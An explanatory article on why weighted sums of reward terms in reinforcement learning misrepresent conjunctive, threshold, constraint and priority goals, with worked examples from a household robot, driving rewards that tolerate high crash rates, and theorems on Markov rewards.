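# Human objectives that combine non-additively and the limits of summed reward terms

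## What adding up reward terms assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and designers state the goal by choosing the rule that produces these numbers. Most tasks have several sides, so designers usually write several terms, multiply each by a fixed number and add the results. This weighted sum is easy to write and train on, but it assumes that the sides of a goal relate to one another in a particular way, and many ordinary human goals do not fit that assumption.

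Suppose a household robot clears up after dinner. Its designer gives it two reward components, which are labelled terms that the designer can measure separately. Progress rises from 0 to 1 as the robot washes the dishes and puts them away. Care starts at 1 and drops with every knock, chip and breakage. The robot follows a policy, a rule that determines which action, or mix of actions, it takes in each situation. The return is the total reward it collects over one run, here one evening. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

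### Three sums in one formula

Written out, the quantity that training usually maximises contains three separate additions:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\tau}P_\pi(\tau)\,\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\sum_{c}w_c\,r_c(s_t,a_t)$$

The innermost sum is over components, where each component $c$ contributes its reward $r_c$ times its weight $w_c$ at step $t$, in state $s_t$ and with action $a_t$. The middle sum is over time, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that is below 1 if later rewards count for less. The outer sum is over possible runs $\tau$, each weighted by the probability $P_\pi(\tau)$ that policy $\pi$ produces it, so the total is an expected value.

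Since the formula contains only additions and multiplications by constants, the three sums give the same answer in any order, which is probably why people often don't distinguish them. But they rest on different assumptions, and *Separability*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, gives a counterexample for each. For time, it describes someone who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. The value of tonight's glass depends on whether they had one last night, so the value of the week isn't the sum of the values of each evening considered separately. For chances, it compares a guaranteed utility of 10 with a coin toss between −10 and 30. The expected utilities are equal, yet a sensible person might prefer the guaranteed option.

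Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe rewards as numbers that combine across time and possible consequences. They also restate a theorem that some goals cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation, however many components the reward has. The weights apply to the innermost sum, which adds up the components.

### A fixed exchange rate

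Suppose two policies lead to different outcomes. In outcome A, the robot puts away every dish but handles them so roughly that care falls to 0.1. In outcome B, it puts away half the dishes, with care at 0.5.

| Outcome | Progress | Care | Sum, equal weights | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A scores higher under the sum, but B scores higher under the product and under the minimum, which rates an evening by its worse component. Arithmetic alone can't determine which ranking is right. A canteen with paper plates might be happy with A, while a household that wants its dishes put away in one piece would surely choose B.

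A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between components, which is how much of one makes up exactly for a loss in another. If the weights are $w_p$ for progress and $w_c$ for care, then $w_c/w_p$ extra units of progress make up for one lost unit of care. Making up for failure on one component by doing better on another is called compensation. Going from B to A, care drops by 0.4 and progress rises by 0.5. At equal weights the exchange rate is 1, so the gain more than compensates for the loss. The rate is also the same at every level of care and progress. A fall in care from 1.0 to 0.9, perhaps one small chip, lowers the reward exactly as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0, when the last good plate breaks.

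Raising the weight on care ranks B above A once care weighs more than 1.25 times as much as progress. But no positive weights rank B first when a third outcome, C, is included, even though B is the best of the three by both the minimum and the product. In C, the robot moves so carefully that it damages nothing but puts away only a tenth of the dishes, so progress is 0.1 and care is 1.0. B beats C only if progress weighs more than 1.25 times as much as care, which contradicts the condition for beating A.

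Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps reward components separate, as a list of numbers. *gTLO* (2022), a paper in this field, describes the same gap in general terms: linear weighting misses policies whose expected returns lie in non-convex regions. B is in such a region because it lies below the straight line from A to C.

### Four kinds of goal that resist a fixed price

A conjunctive goal succeeds only if all its parts succeed. The household wants the dishes put away and unbroken, and Abel and Ho give the example of running the Boston marathon without getting injured. While one part is failing, more of the other adds no value, so the right exchange rate between the two depends on how well each is currently satisfied. A threshold, meaning a level below which the goal fails or above which more adds no value, has the same effect within a single component. For example, rinsing water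 has to be hot enough to be hygienic, and washing a clean plate again adds nothing.

The other two kinds are a problem for summed rewards because they should allow no trade-offs. A hard constraint is a condition that must hold whatever the robot could gain by breaking it, such as never leaving the gas on. Lexical priority is a strict ranking in which a lower concern counts only when all higher ones tie. A family might put a child's safety first, then the dishes, then the electricity bill, meaning that no saving on the bill makes up for even the smallest loss of safety.

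### When a sum can represent a goal

Nobody has to add raw scores. A designer can first bend each component, by capping it at some level, say, or taking its square root, and add afterwards. This gives the wider additive form

$$V(x_1,\dots,x_n)=V_1(x_1)+\dots+V_n(x_n),$$

where each $V_i$ may be any function of its own component. The form has room for some thresholds. A cleanliness term that rises to 1 and then stays flat is still one term of a sum.

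In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when preferences have an additive form. *Separability* explains the result without the topology. If preferences are complete and transitive and at least three components matter, an additive form exists exactly when the preferences are strongly separable. This means that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the levels of any components on which they agree.

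The chapter's example is a search for a flat. At £500 a month, the tenant prefers 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² by the beach, but at £400 the tenant prefers the flat by the beach. Because the price changes the trade-off between size and location, no separate scores for size, location and price can add up to these choices. Checking one component at a time would not reveal the problem, because the tenant may well prefer more space, a better location and a lower rent when the other two components are fixed.

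Two components need a different test, because there is no third component for the trade-off to depend on. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) describe a graphical one in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*. Here, it means plotting value against progress twice, with care fixed at a different level each time. The value function is additive exactly when the curves for any two levels of care differ only by a vertical shift. The minimum of progress and care fails this test. With care at 0.1 its curve goes flat at 0.1, while with care at 0.5 it rises to 0.5, so the gap between the curves grows from 0 to 0.4.

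No rescaling of the parts lets a sum represent "both must hold". Let $x$ and $y$ each be 1 if their part holds and 0 if it fails, and suppose $f(x)+g(y)$ ranks the outcomes correctly. The three outcomes where at least one part fails must rank equally, so $f(0)+g(0)=f(1)+g(0)=f(0)+g(1)$. Then $f(0)=f(1)$ and $g(0)=g(1)$, so the outcome where both parts hold gets the same score as the other three, which contradicts the assumption that the ranking is correct.

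1. With the first part failed, the second makes no difference, so $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally bad. Then $f(0)+g(0)=f(0)+g(1)$, which gives $g(0)=g(1)$.
2. But then $f(1)+g(1)=f(1)+g(0)$, so $(1,1)$ only ties with $(1,0)$, when full success has to beat half.

Since $f$ and $g$ could be any functions, no weights, caps or curves help. (Over strictly positive scores a product does turn into a sum, through logarithms, but 0 has no logarithm, and the proof turns on the zeros.)

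The premise that half a success is worth no more than none is disputable. Many people would place some value on unbroken dishes even if they were still on the table. If $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ both beat $(0,0)$, a sum can rank the four outcomes correctly but still fail to capture preferences between gambles. Suppose one robot has an equal chance of completing both parts of the job or neither, while another always completes exactly one part, with an equal chance of it being either. Each part succeeds half the time with either robot, so every additive value gives them the same average. A household that values the parts mainly in combination would prefer the first robot.

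Additivity under risk therefore requires more than ranking sure outcomes correctly. In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, Fishburn (1965) defined it using gambles over outcomes with several components. Fishburn remarked that most procedures for rating people and products rely on this kind of independence, often without stating it.

The other kinds of goal are hard to express as sums for different reasons. When outcomes are certain, a sum can represent a hard constraint as a penalty larger than any possible gain. When outcomes are uncertain, however, a gain can outweigh that penalty if the probability of breaking the constraint is small enough. Lexical priority passes Debreu's independence test, because a level that two outcomes share never affects how they rank on everything else. It fails a further technical condition that applies when levels vary continuously. Every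 level of safety would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the outcomes at that level, and the line cannot contain that many non-overlapping intervals.

### Why designers like sums anyway

Adding reward terms is appealing partly for computational reasons, because many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a situation equal to the reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that a non-linear function of the totals violates this assumption, so the learner may need an augmented state consisting of the current situation and the rewards collected so far. For example, if the kitchen robot's care score has already fallen to 0.1, the minimum for the evening can never rise above 0.1, however many dishes the robot still puts away. What it should do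 next depends on what it has already broken, which a description of the remaining dishes does not include.

Sums also make choices explainable. The expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy is the action's Q-value. When the reward is a sum of components, with any weights already multiplied in, the Q-value is a sum too:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, uses this identity to explain an agent's choices. Its opening example is a car in a racing game that swerves either to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. The reason can be read from the component Q-values but not from their total. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, the method subtracts their Q-values component by component. For a robot that chooses A over B at equal weights,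 the differences are +0.25 for progress and −0.20 for care, so A's advantage in progress compensates for its disadvantage in care. When there are many components, the method looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total disadvantage.

The split is accurate only if every component's value is calculated for the same future behaviour. An earlier method, HRA, trained each component's Q-value as though the agent would choose all later actions to maximise that component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ended the episode. One step below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall because its gold value still included a later trip to the gold, which taking the treasure would have prevented. Their own algorithm chooses the next action by its total value and then updates every component using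 that action. They proved that each component converges to its correct value when the values are stored in a table.

Later work has applied the same identity. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) studied charts with one "reward bar" per component as explanations for people outside the field. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds component values to a common family of training algorithms so designers can see why learning has gone wrong. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites an existing reward function's code to return each component separately.

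Neither an expected minimum nor an expected product splits this way. A policy that tosses a coin each evening to choose between A and C averages 0.55 on both progress and care. A steadier policy that scores 0.55 on both every evening has the same averages. But the expected minimum is 0.1 for the coin-tossing policy and 0.55 for the steady one, and the expected product is 0.10 against about 0.30. The component averages don't determine the value, so no chart with one bar per component can add up to it.

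It now also matters whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. The minimum of the coin-tosser's averages is 0.55, which is better than B, but the average of its nightly minimums is 0.1, which is much worse. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) makes the general point that a linear function selects the same policies whether it is applied to average outcomes, whole runs or individual rewards, while a non-linear function can select different ones.

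### The defence of linear rewards

The best defence of summing reward terms is that any non-linearity in a goal can go inside the basis functions, which turn a situation into the numbers that the weights multiply. This argument goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2000 paper on inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Shi and Knox (2026) restate it in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* to justify their own method. On this view, linear rewards also keep the computation feasible, are generally sufficient, and can relax constraints into penalty terms. Shi and Knox add that linear rewards are easy to interpret.

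Their method also depends on linearity. It finds the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of invented outcomes, and each answer rules out the possible weights on one side of a flat plane. They guarantee that the answers never conflict, but when the person has a conjunctive goal, the answers are consistent because of which questions the method selects. Suppose the person prefers B to A. The method then discards every set of weights in which care counts for less than 1.25 times progress. All the remaining weights rank C above B, so the method has no reason to ask about B and C. If it had asked, the person would have chosen B again, and no weights would have fitted both answers.

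An earlier step in the framework might, however, catch the problem. Before fitting any weights, the designer lists the objectives and asks why each one matters. This might show that "put away" and "whole" serve one objective, a cupboard of usable dishes. *Separability* makes the same argument in philosophical terms. If a person's preferences over a list of attributes are not separable, then arguably the list leaves out some of their basic desires. For example, someone who likes pleasure to be steady from day to day wants pleasure on each day and also wants constancy.

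A term worth 1 when the dishes are away and whole, and 0 otherwise, is a legitimate reward term. But a designer could merge the parts of any goal that numbers can represent into one term and call it a sum of one term. A goal is additive or not relative to a given list of labelled parts, and the merged term drops the separate labels for progress and care. There is now one Q-value instead of two, so the designer can no longer tell from a low value whether the robot was slow or clumsy, and can no longer increase the weight on care separately. The designer can still log progress and care, but those logs no longer add up to the value the robot maximises.

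One compromise keeps both labels and adds a term for their combination, as in $V=ax+by+cxy$. The general version, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales list as the multilinear decomposition, has a coefficient for every subset of the components. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, so the designer has to know in advance which few combinations matter.

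## Driving rewards that put a price on a crash

Exchange rates between reward terms are easy to see in research on automated driving, because researchers publish their weights and nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad. One highway-driving reward from 2019 gave 0.5 points for overtaking another car and subtracted 10 for a collision, so twenty overtakes offset one crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) works out what exchange rates like this imply.

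They gathered every paper they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues devoted to automated driving, for a total of 19. They examined 10 closely. Only one of these had published its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step in full, so they usually had to write to the authors for the missing details. They excluded one of the 10 from the calculations because its simulated cars apparently could not collide, leaving nine.

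### Stay parked, or drive and crash

The first test compares a run in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues presume that anyone with a stake would prefer that the car stay parked. They estimated each run's total reward, and seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, now a standard driving simulator, used a reward that gave 1 point per metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It subtracted 2 points if the car ended up wholly in the other lane and 0.00002 for a collision with full damage, so the two penalties together cancelled only about two metres of progress. On a 1 km trip, a car that crashes halfway gets 501 points, while a car that stays parked gets none.

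Other collision penalties are larger in points but still small relative to the reward for driving. A 2019 reward for driving round a roundabout subtracted 10 points for a collision but added up to 5 points every tenth of a second, so two-tenths of a second of driving at the maximum reward could offset a collision. The penalty applies only once, and it is easy to forget how many steps add a reward for progress.

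Sometimes the parked car scores lower than the crashed one because the reward penalizes standing still. A 2020 reward penalized the car at every step for falling short of its target speed, which put the parked car thousands of points behind. Only two of the nine rewards passed: a 2018 reward for crossing intersections with obstructed views, and the reward of LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

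| Reward function | Parked | Crash halfway | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Target speed (2020) | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Intersection (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their stated formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to their final result.)

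These totals leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would not fix the CARLA reward, because the penalty comes at the end of the run and discounting shrinks it more than the reward for earlier progress.

A better objection is that all nine functions score a completed trip above a crash, so a car that can drive safely scores higher by doing so. The problem arises when the car might not arrive safely, because the reward then determines how much risk of a crash is acceptable.

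### How many kilometres per crash

The second test offers a choice between staying parked and taking a gamble. With probability $p$ the car completes its trip, and otherwise it crashes halfway. If the reward ranks a crash below parking and parking below a completed trip, then some value of $p$ makes the two options equally good (utility theory calls this assumption the continuity axiom). Writing $G$ for the return of a run, that value solves

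$$G(\text{idle})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Any car more reliable than this scores better by driving than by staying parked. To turn $p$ into a crash rate, note that the car completes $p/(1-p)$ trips for every trip that ends in a crash, and the crashed trip adds another half. So

$$\text{km per crash}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)\times\text{trip length}.$$

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 100 points for a crash. For a 10 km trip, staying parked scores 0, completing the trip scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. If the car completes the trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and parking have the same expected score when $0=10p-95(1-p)$, which gives $p=95/105$, or about 0.905. At that probability, the car completes an average of 9.5 trips for each crash, so it drives 95 + 5 = 100 km per crash. Driving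 therefore has a higher expected score than parking if the car crashes less than once per 100 km.

At 1 point per kilometre, a penalty of 100 gives 100 km whatever the length of the trip. For a trip of $L$ kilometres and a penalty of $C$, the ratio $p/(1-p)$ is $(C-L/2)/L$, which equals $C/L-1/2$. Adding the half trip gives $C/L$ trips, and multiplying by $L$ gives $C$ kilometres. The penalty alone therefore sets the crash rate that is acceptable under this reward.

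This holds only if the parked car scores 0. If it loses 10 points for never arriving, the same penalty of 100 allows a crash every 47.5 km. Penalizing the car for standing still raises the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked, even though the crash penalty hasn't changed.

Knox and colleagues found $p=0.83$ for the intersection reward. Its trips are only about 20 metres long, so a crash every 0.11 km is acceptable under that reward. For LeTS-Drive, they found $p=0.96$, which makes a crash every 1.02 km acceptable.

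They then compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash more often per kilometre than any other age group, and the authors multiplied that group's rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. None of the nine reward functions required a crash rate lower than this estimate. Under LeTS-Drive, the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers and still be rated acceptable.

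The comparison is rough, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should hold to real-world standards. Police never hear about many minor collisions, but a simulator counts them all. The LeTS-Drive penalty also grows with the square of the car's speed, and the calculation assumes an impact at walking pace. At an impact speed of 10 metres per second, with the other figures unchanged, the tolerated rate becomes one crash per 45 km. Even that is more than 40 times the estimated rate for drunk teenagers.

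### The car that will not move

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites human crash rates that range from one per 24,800 km in San Francisco to one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States. If the reward is 1 point per kilometre, the crash penalty would have to be raised to between 24,800 and 800,000 points to match those rates.

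An agent at the start of training might crash every kilometre. It would then gain 1 point and lose at least 24,800 for each kilometre it drove, so it would score higher by parking. Knox and colleagues take this objection seriously. The agent's current policy would indeed be too dangerous to use, but a parked car gathers no driving experience, so the policy might never improve.

*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a simulated driver that, without intervention, would learn to brake to a standstill to avoid collisions. The designers added a minimum speed, low enough that the car could still stop safely with gentle braking. Another common fix is to end the run if the car stays still for too long. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists 11 papers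 that do this.

A third fix is to penalize the car for waiting, but this can backfire. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the waiting penalties add up to more than the collision penalty, the car gets a higher total reward by driving into the obstacle. The roundabout reward subtracts 1 point per second of waiting and 10 points for a collision, which also ends the run, so waiting matches the collision penalty after only ten seconds. A car with no prospect of moving again before the time limit should therefore crash immediately.

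Knox and colleagues suggest two solutions. Designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Or they can decide on the true penalty first, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the driving improves, so that by the end the agent is learning from the reward they intended.

Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, use a schedule of this kind. Their reward is a sum of eight terms. During training, the collision penalty rises from 1 to 2.69 points, while a reward for progress falls to zero. On 512 real highway scenes not used in training, 96.3% of agents reached their goal without causing a collision with another vehicle, compared with 83.9% when the schedule was removed. However, the version without the schedule also lacked a second one, which made traffic denser late in training,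 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rising penalty.

The result supports raising a penalty gradually, but gives little evidence on whether this method can reach a realistic penalty. Even at the end of training, a collision subtracts 2.69 points, less than the 3.3 points added for reaching the goal at the right speed and heading.

### Summed rewards in recent work

Most of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed in 2024 summed their reward terms, often without weights. The only method they found for checking a reward function was the set of tests by Knox and colleagues, which a person has to apply by hand.

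Driving rewards are still commonly sums of separate terms. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that use CARLA and found that the most frequent terms included penalties for collisions, rewards for speed control and penalties for leaving the lane centre. According to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), designers generally write driving rewards by hand from expert intuition, typically combining terms for speed, lane-keeping and collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains its baseline drivers on a sum of nine terms, with a collision coefficient of 0.5 in a simple version and 3.0 in a more complex one.

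Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draws the collision coefficient at random between 0 and 1 and increases the penalty with speed. With a coefficient of 0.5, a car that collides at 10 metres per second loses 1 point, as much as it earns from four waypoints. At coefficients of 0.5 or higher, a collision also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever it could still have earned on top of the penalty.

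Rewards vary more in end-to-end systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes rewards built from rules and benchmark metrics, from hand-weighted components, and from models that learn what to reward. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still lists the practice of compressing safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into one number as a source of biased training. Learned rewards can also penalize crashes too lightly, and Knox and colleagues recommend running their tests on them as well.

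### The sum or the weights?

Much of the problem lies in how the weights are chosen. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight described much the same process of writing a linear reward, training an agent on it, and adjusting the weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. This process finds weights that suit a particular algorithm and length of training, but it never requires anyone to decide how many crashes per kilometre would be acceptable.

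People accept some risk whenever they drive, and governments already price small risks of death, so putting a price on a crash isn't absurd in itself. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, so that the parts share a unit and need no further weights. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million kilometres under the department's value. People could then debate the right question, which is whether that rate is strict enough.

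A small collision penalty doesn't always produce a reckless driver, because even a summed reward with badly set penalties favours safe driving when the agent can achieve it. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their agents 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracted 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. In 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, each nine seconds long, 99.8% of agents reached their goals and only 0.44% collided.

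The small penalty matters more for the crashes that remain. At 0.75 points per collision, a collision rate of 0.44% lowers an agent's average return by 0.0033 points, out of a possible 1. Eliminating the remaining collisions would barely change the return, so the reward provides little training signal for doing so. These agents still crash about once every 30 minutes, and Cornelisse and colleagues say their driving is well below human ability.

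A higher penalty would help with that, but no finite penalty can make a crash unacceptable regardless of the reward. In the roundabout example, a penalty a hundred times larger extends the tolerable wait from ten seconds to about 17 minutes, after which ramming the obstacle is again the better choice. A human driver may accept a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone on the way to work, yet refuse to run a person over for any reward. A weighted sum can't represent both attitudes, because it penalizes the certain collision exactly a million times as much as the small risk, and a large enough reward will always outweigh that penalty.

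Knox and colleagues also warn that a linear reward may be the wrong form if success means reaching the destination without a collision, which is a conjunctive goal. Qiu and colleagues define an agent's success this way but train on a sum. Cornelisse and colleagues also train on a sum, although they count a scene as solved only if every car arrives without colliding or leaving the road. In their simulator, a car can keep driving after a collision. If it hits another car once and then reaches its goal, it earns 0.25 points, more than it would get for staying parked. A collision penalty above 1 would reverse that ranking.

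Changing the weights can't correct every ranking, though. Knox and colleagues compare two ride services whose rewards depend on the share of the route completed. One always drops its passengers exactly halfway. The other cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both complete half the route on average, so they score the same whatever the weight on progress. Knox and colleagues would choose the service that cancels for their own commutes, and a reward function could match that preference only if it also rewarded arriving.

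## Four goals that no single reward function ranks correctly

Rewarding arrival fixes the ride-service example, but for many goals no extra reward term can correct the misranking. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, however complicated that dependence is.

$J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on component $i$. For the kitchen robot, these returns are its average progress and average care over many evenings. Skalse and Abate define an objective as any rule that takes the list $J_1,\dots,J_k$ and ranks all policies. A reward function expresses the objective if it puts every pair of policies in the same order as the objective does.

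### The four objectives

Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with four objectives. LexMax applies lexical priority to the expected returns. MaxMin rates a policy by its worst component. MaxSat counts how many components reach their thresholds $c_i$. ConSat maximises one component until it reaches a floor $c$, then maximises another while keeping the first at or above $c$.

Suppose three policies have the same average scores as the earlier outcomes A, B and C. Policy A averages 1.0 on progress and 0.1 on care, B averages 0.5 on both, and C averages 0.1 on progress and 1.0 on care. In the table, LexMax puts care first, ConSat sets a floor on care, and every threshold is 0.5.

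| Objective | $\pi_2$ ranks above $\pi_1$ when | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | $J_i(\pi_2)>J_i(\pi_1)$ for the first $i$ on which they differ | C, B, A |
| MaxMin | $\min_i J_i(\pi_2)>\min_i J_i(\pi_1)$ | B, then A and C tied |
| MaxSat | $J_i(\pi_2)\ge c_i$ for more components than $J_i(\pi_1)\ge c_i$ | B, then A and C tied |
| ConSat | $J_1(\pi_1)<c$ and $J_1(\pi_2)>J_1(\pi_1)$, or both reach $c$ and $J_2(\pi_2)>J_2(\pi_1)$ | B, C, A |

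(The printed definition of MaxSat has its inequality backwards, but the proof uses the version given here.)

No positive weights rank B above both A and C, so a weighted sum misranks these policies for three of the objectives. It can match LexMax here, since doubling the weight on care gives the order C, B, A. It fails to match LexMax only when the comparison includes more policies.

### If any reward works, a weighted sum works

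Skalse and Abate's Theorem 1 shows that if some Markov reward ranks all policies as the objective does, then there are weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ for which the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$ ranks them that way too. Proving that no weighted sum works therefore rules out every other Markov reward as well.

The proof starts from the fact that expected returns are linear in how often each state and action occurs:

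$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}m_\pi(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

Here $m_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted. The same formula holds for any other Markov reward, with the same $m_\pi$.

The objective depends only on average progress and average care, so it ranks two policies equally if they match on both. Any reward that expresses the objective must then give those policies equal returns. If the reward also included a small bonus for time spent at the sink, it would give different returns to some policies that the objective ranks equally.

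Any change in the frequencies that leaves every $J_i$ the same must also leave the new reward's return the same. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the $J_i$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The argument requires that real policies can produce such changes. They can, because small adjustments to a policy that gives every action some probability can move the frequencies in any direction the environment allows.

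Skalse and Abate point out that this result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reward version, the components take the place of the members.

A weighted sum can express MaxSat only when no threshold separates any two policies, meaning that for each threshold, either every policy meets it or none does. With $k$ thresholds, MaxSat has at most $k+1$ grades, from none met to all met. But if a weighted sum gives two policies different values, policies that mix their behaviour take every value in between, so it has infinitely many grades.

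No single reward function ranks policies as MaxMin does, because the minimum first rises and then falls as a policy shifts gradually from all progress to all care, while a weighted sum rises throughout, falls throughout or stays level. Skalse and Abate make an exception for cases where one component is the lowest under every policy, so that the others never count. They overlook a second exception, where all the components rank policies in the same order. The minimum then ranks them in that order too, even if no component is always the lowest. For example, one component's return might always be twice the other's, with both ranging from negative to positive.

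In ConSat, more progress doesn't help a policy that is below the floor on care, while only progress counts above the floor, so no fixed weighting of the two works in both regions. The exceptions are when the two components rank all policies alike, when no policy reaches the floor, or when every policy does.

Suppose LexMax puts care first and uses progress only to break ties. If progress has any weight in the sum, some policy gives up a little care for a larger gain in progress, and the sum wrongly ranks it above the more careful one. If progress has no weight, the sum can't break ties between equally careful policies. The exceptions are cases where the lower components never matter, because each of them either rates all policies the same, ranks them as the top component does, or ranks them in exactly the opposite order.

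This argument depends on randomised policies. A robot that can mix two actions in any proportion can make the loss of care arbitrarily small. If the robot had only a finite set of deterministic policies, there would be a smallest nonzero difference in care between them, and a large enough weight on care would reproduce LexMax exactly.

### The balanced policy and the coin toss

Suppose three policies have average returns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With non-negative weights $w$ and $1-w$, the balanced policy scores 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. No non-negative weights make the balanced policy best, even though its worse component is 0.4 and theirs is 0. Randomising between policies makes more average returns achievable. Choosing either of the first two with equal probability gives (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced policy on both components.

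Another policy could toss a coin each evening and follow one extreme or the other. It averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced policy on both components, so MaxMin as Skalse and Abate define it ranks the coin toss first. As with the earlier coin toss between A and C, the result changes if we take the minimum each evening and then average. The coin toss gets 0 because it never delivers both things on the same evening, while a balanced policy that scores the same every evening gets 0.4.

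The average returns of all policies, including randomised ones, fill a convex region on a graph, so the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Here the outer edge runs from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the balanced policy lies inside that edge. A sum with equal weights gives the coin toss the highest score, but it gives both extremes and every biased coin the same score, so training on that sum could end at any of them. With unequal weights, training would end at an extreme.

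The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), by the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári, finds the same kind of tie when a designer turns constraints into weighted terms. It also proves a fact that undermines one of Skalse and Abate's explanations for why Markov rewards cannot express MaxMin. They suggest that the best choice between a step that adds progress and one that adds care may depend on how much of each the agent has already collected.

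However, Szepesvári shows that for every policy, including those that remember the whole run, some policy that uses only the current state has the same frequencies $m_\pi$. In each state, the new policy takes each action in the same overall proportion as the old one did there. Equal frequencies mean equal averages, so optimising an objective defined on averages never requires memory, though it may require randomisation. The explanation based on past collection fits the goal of doing well on both components in the same run, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover.

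Skalse and Abate do have one result about single runs. Someone might prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. The usual way to represent this preference is to apply a function with diminishing returns, such as a logarithm, to the total for the run. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible runs alike, then one reward's totals are a straight-line function of the other's. So applying a function with diminishing returns to one Markov reward's totals can't produce the totals of another. The exception is environments shaped like a tree, in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Each state then records how the agent got there, so the reward can depend on the history of the run.

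### Making one policy best is easier

A designer who cares only about the best policy has far more freedom. Any deterministic, stationary policy (one that never randomises and uses only the current state) is optimal under some Markov reward. Skalse and Abate's construction gives 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. It can make the balanced policy the only optimal one, which no weighted sum of progress and care can do. So the rule that a weighted sum works if any reward does applies to ranking all policies, but not to choosing one.

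A Markov reward determines which actions are best in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal, however it mixes them. A Markov reward therefore can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. That policy is optimal only if all three moves are equally good, in which case always playing rock is optimal too.

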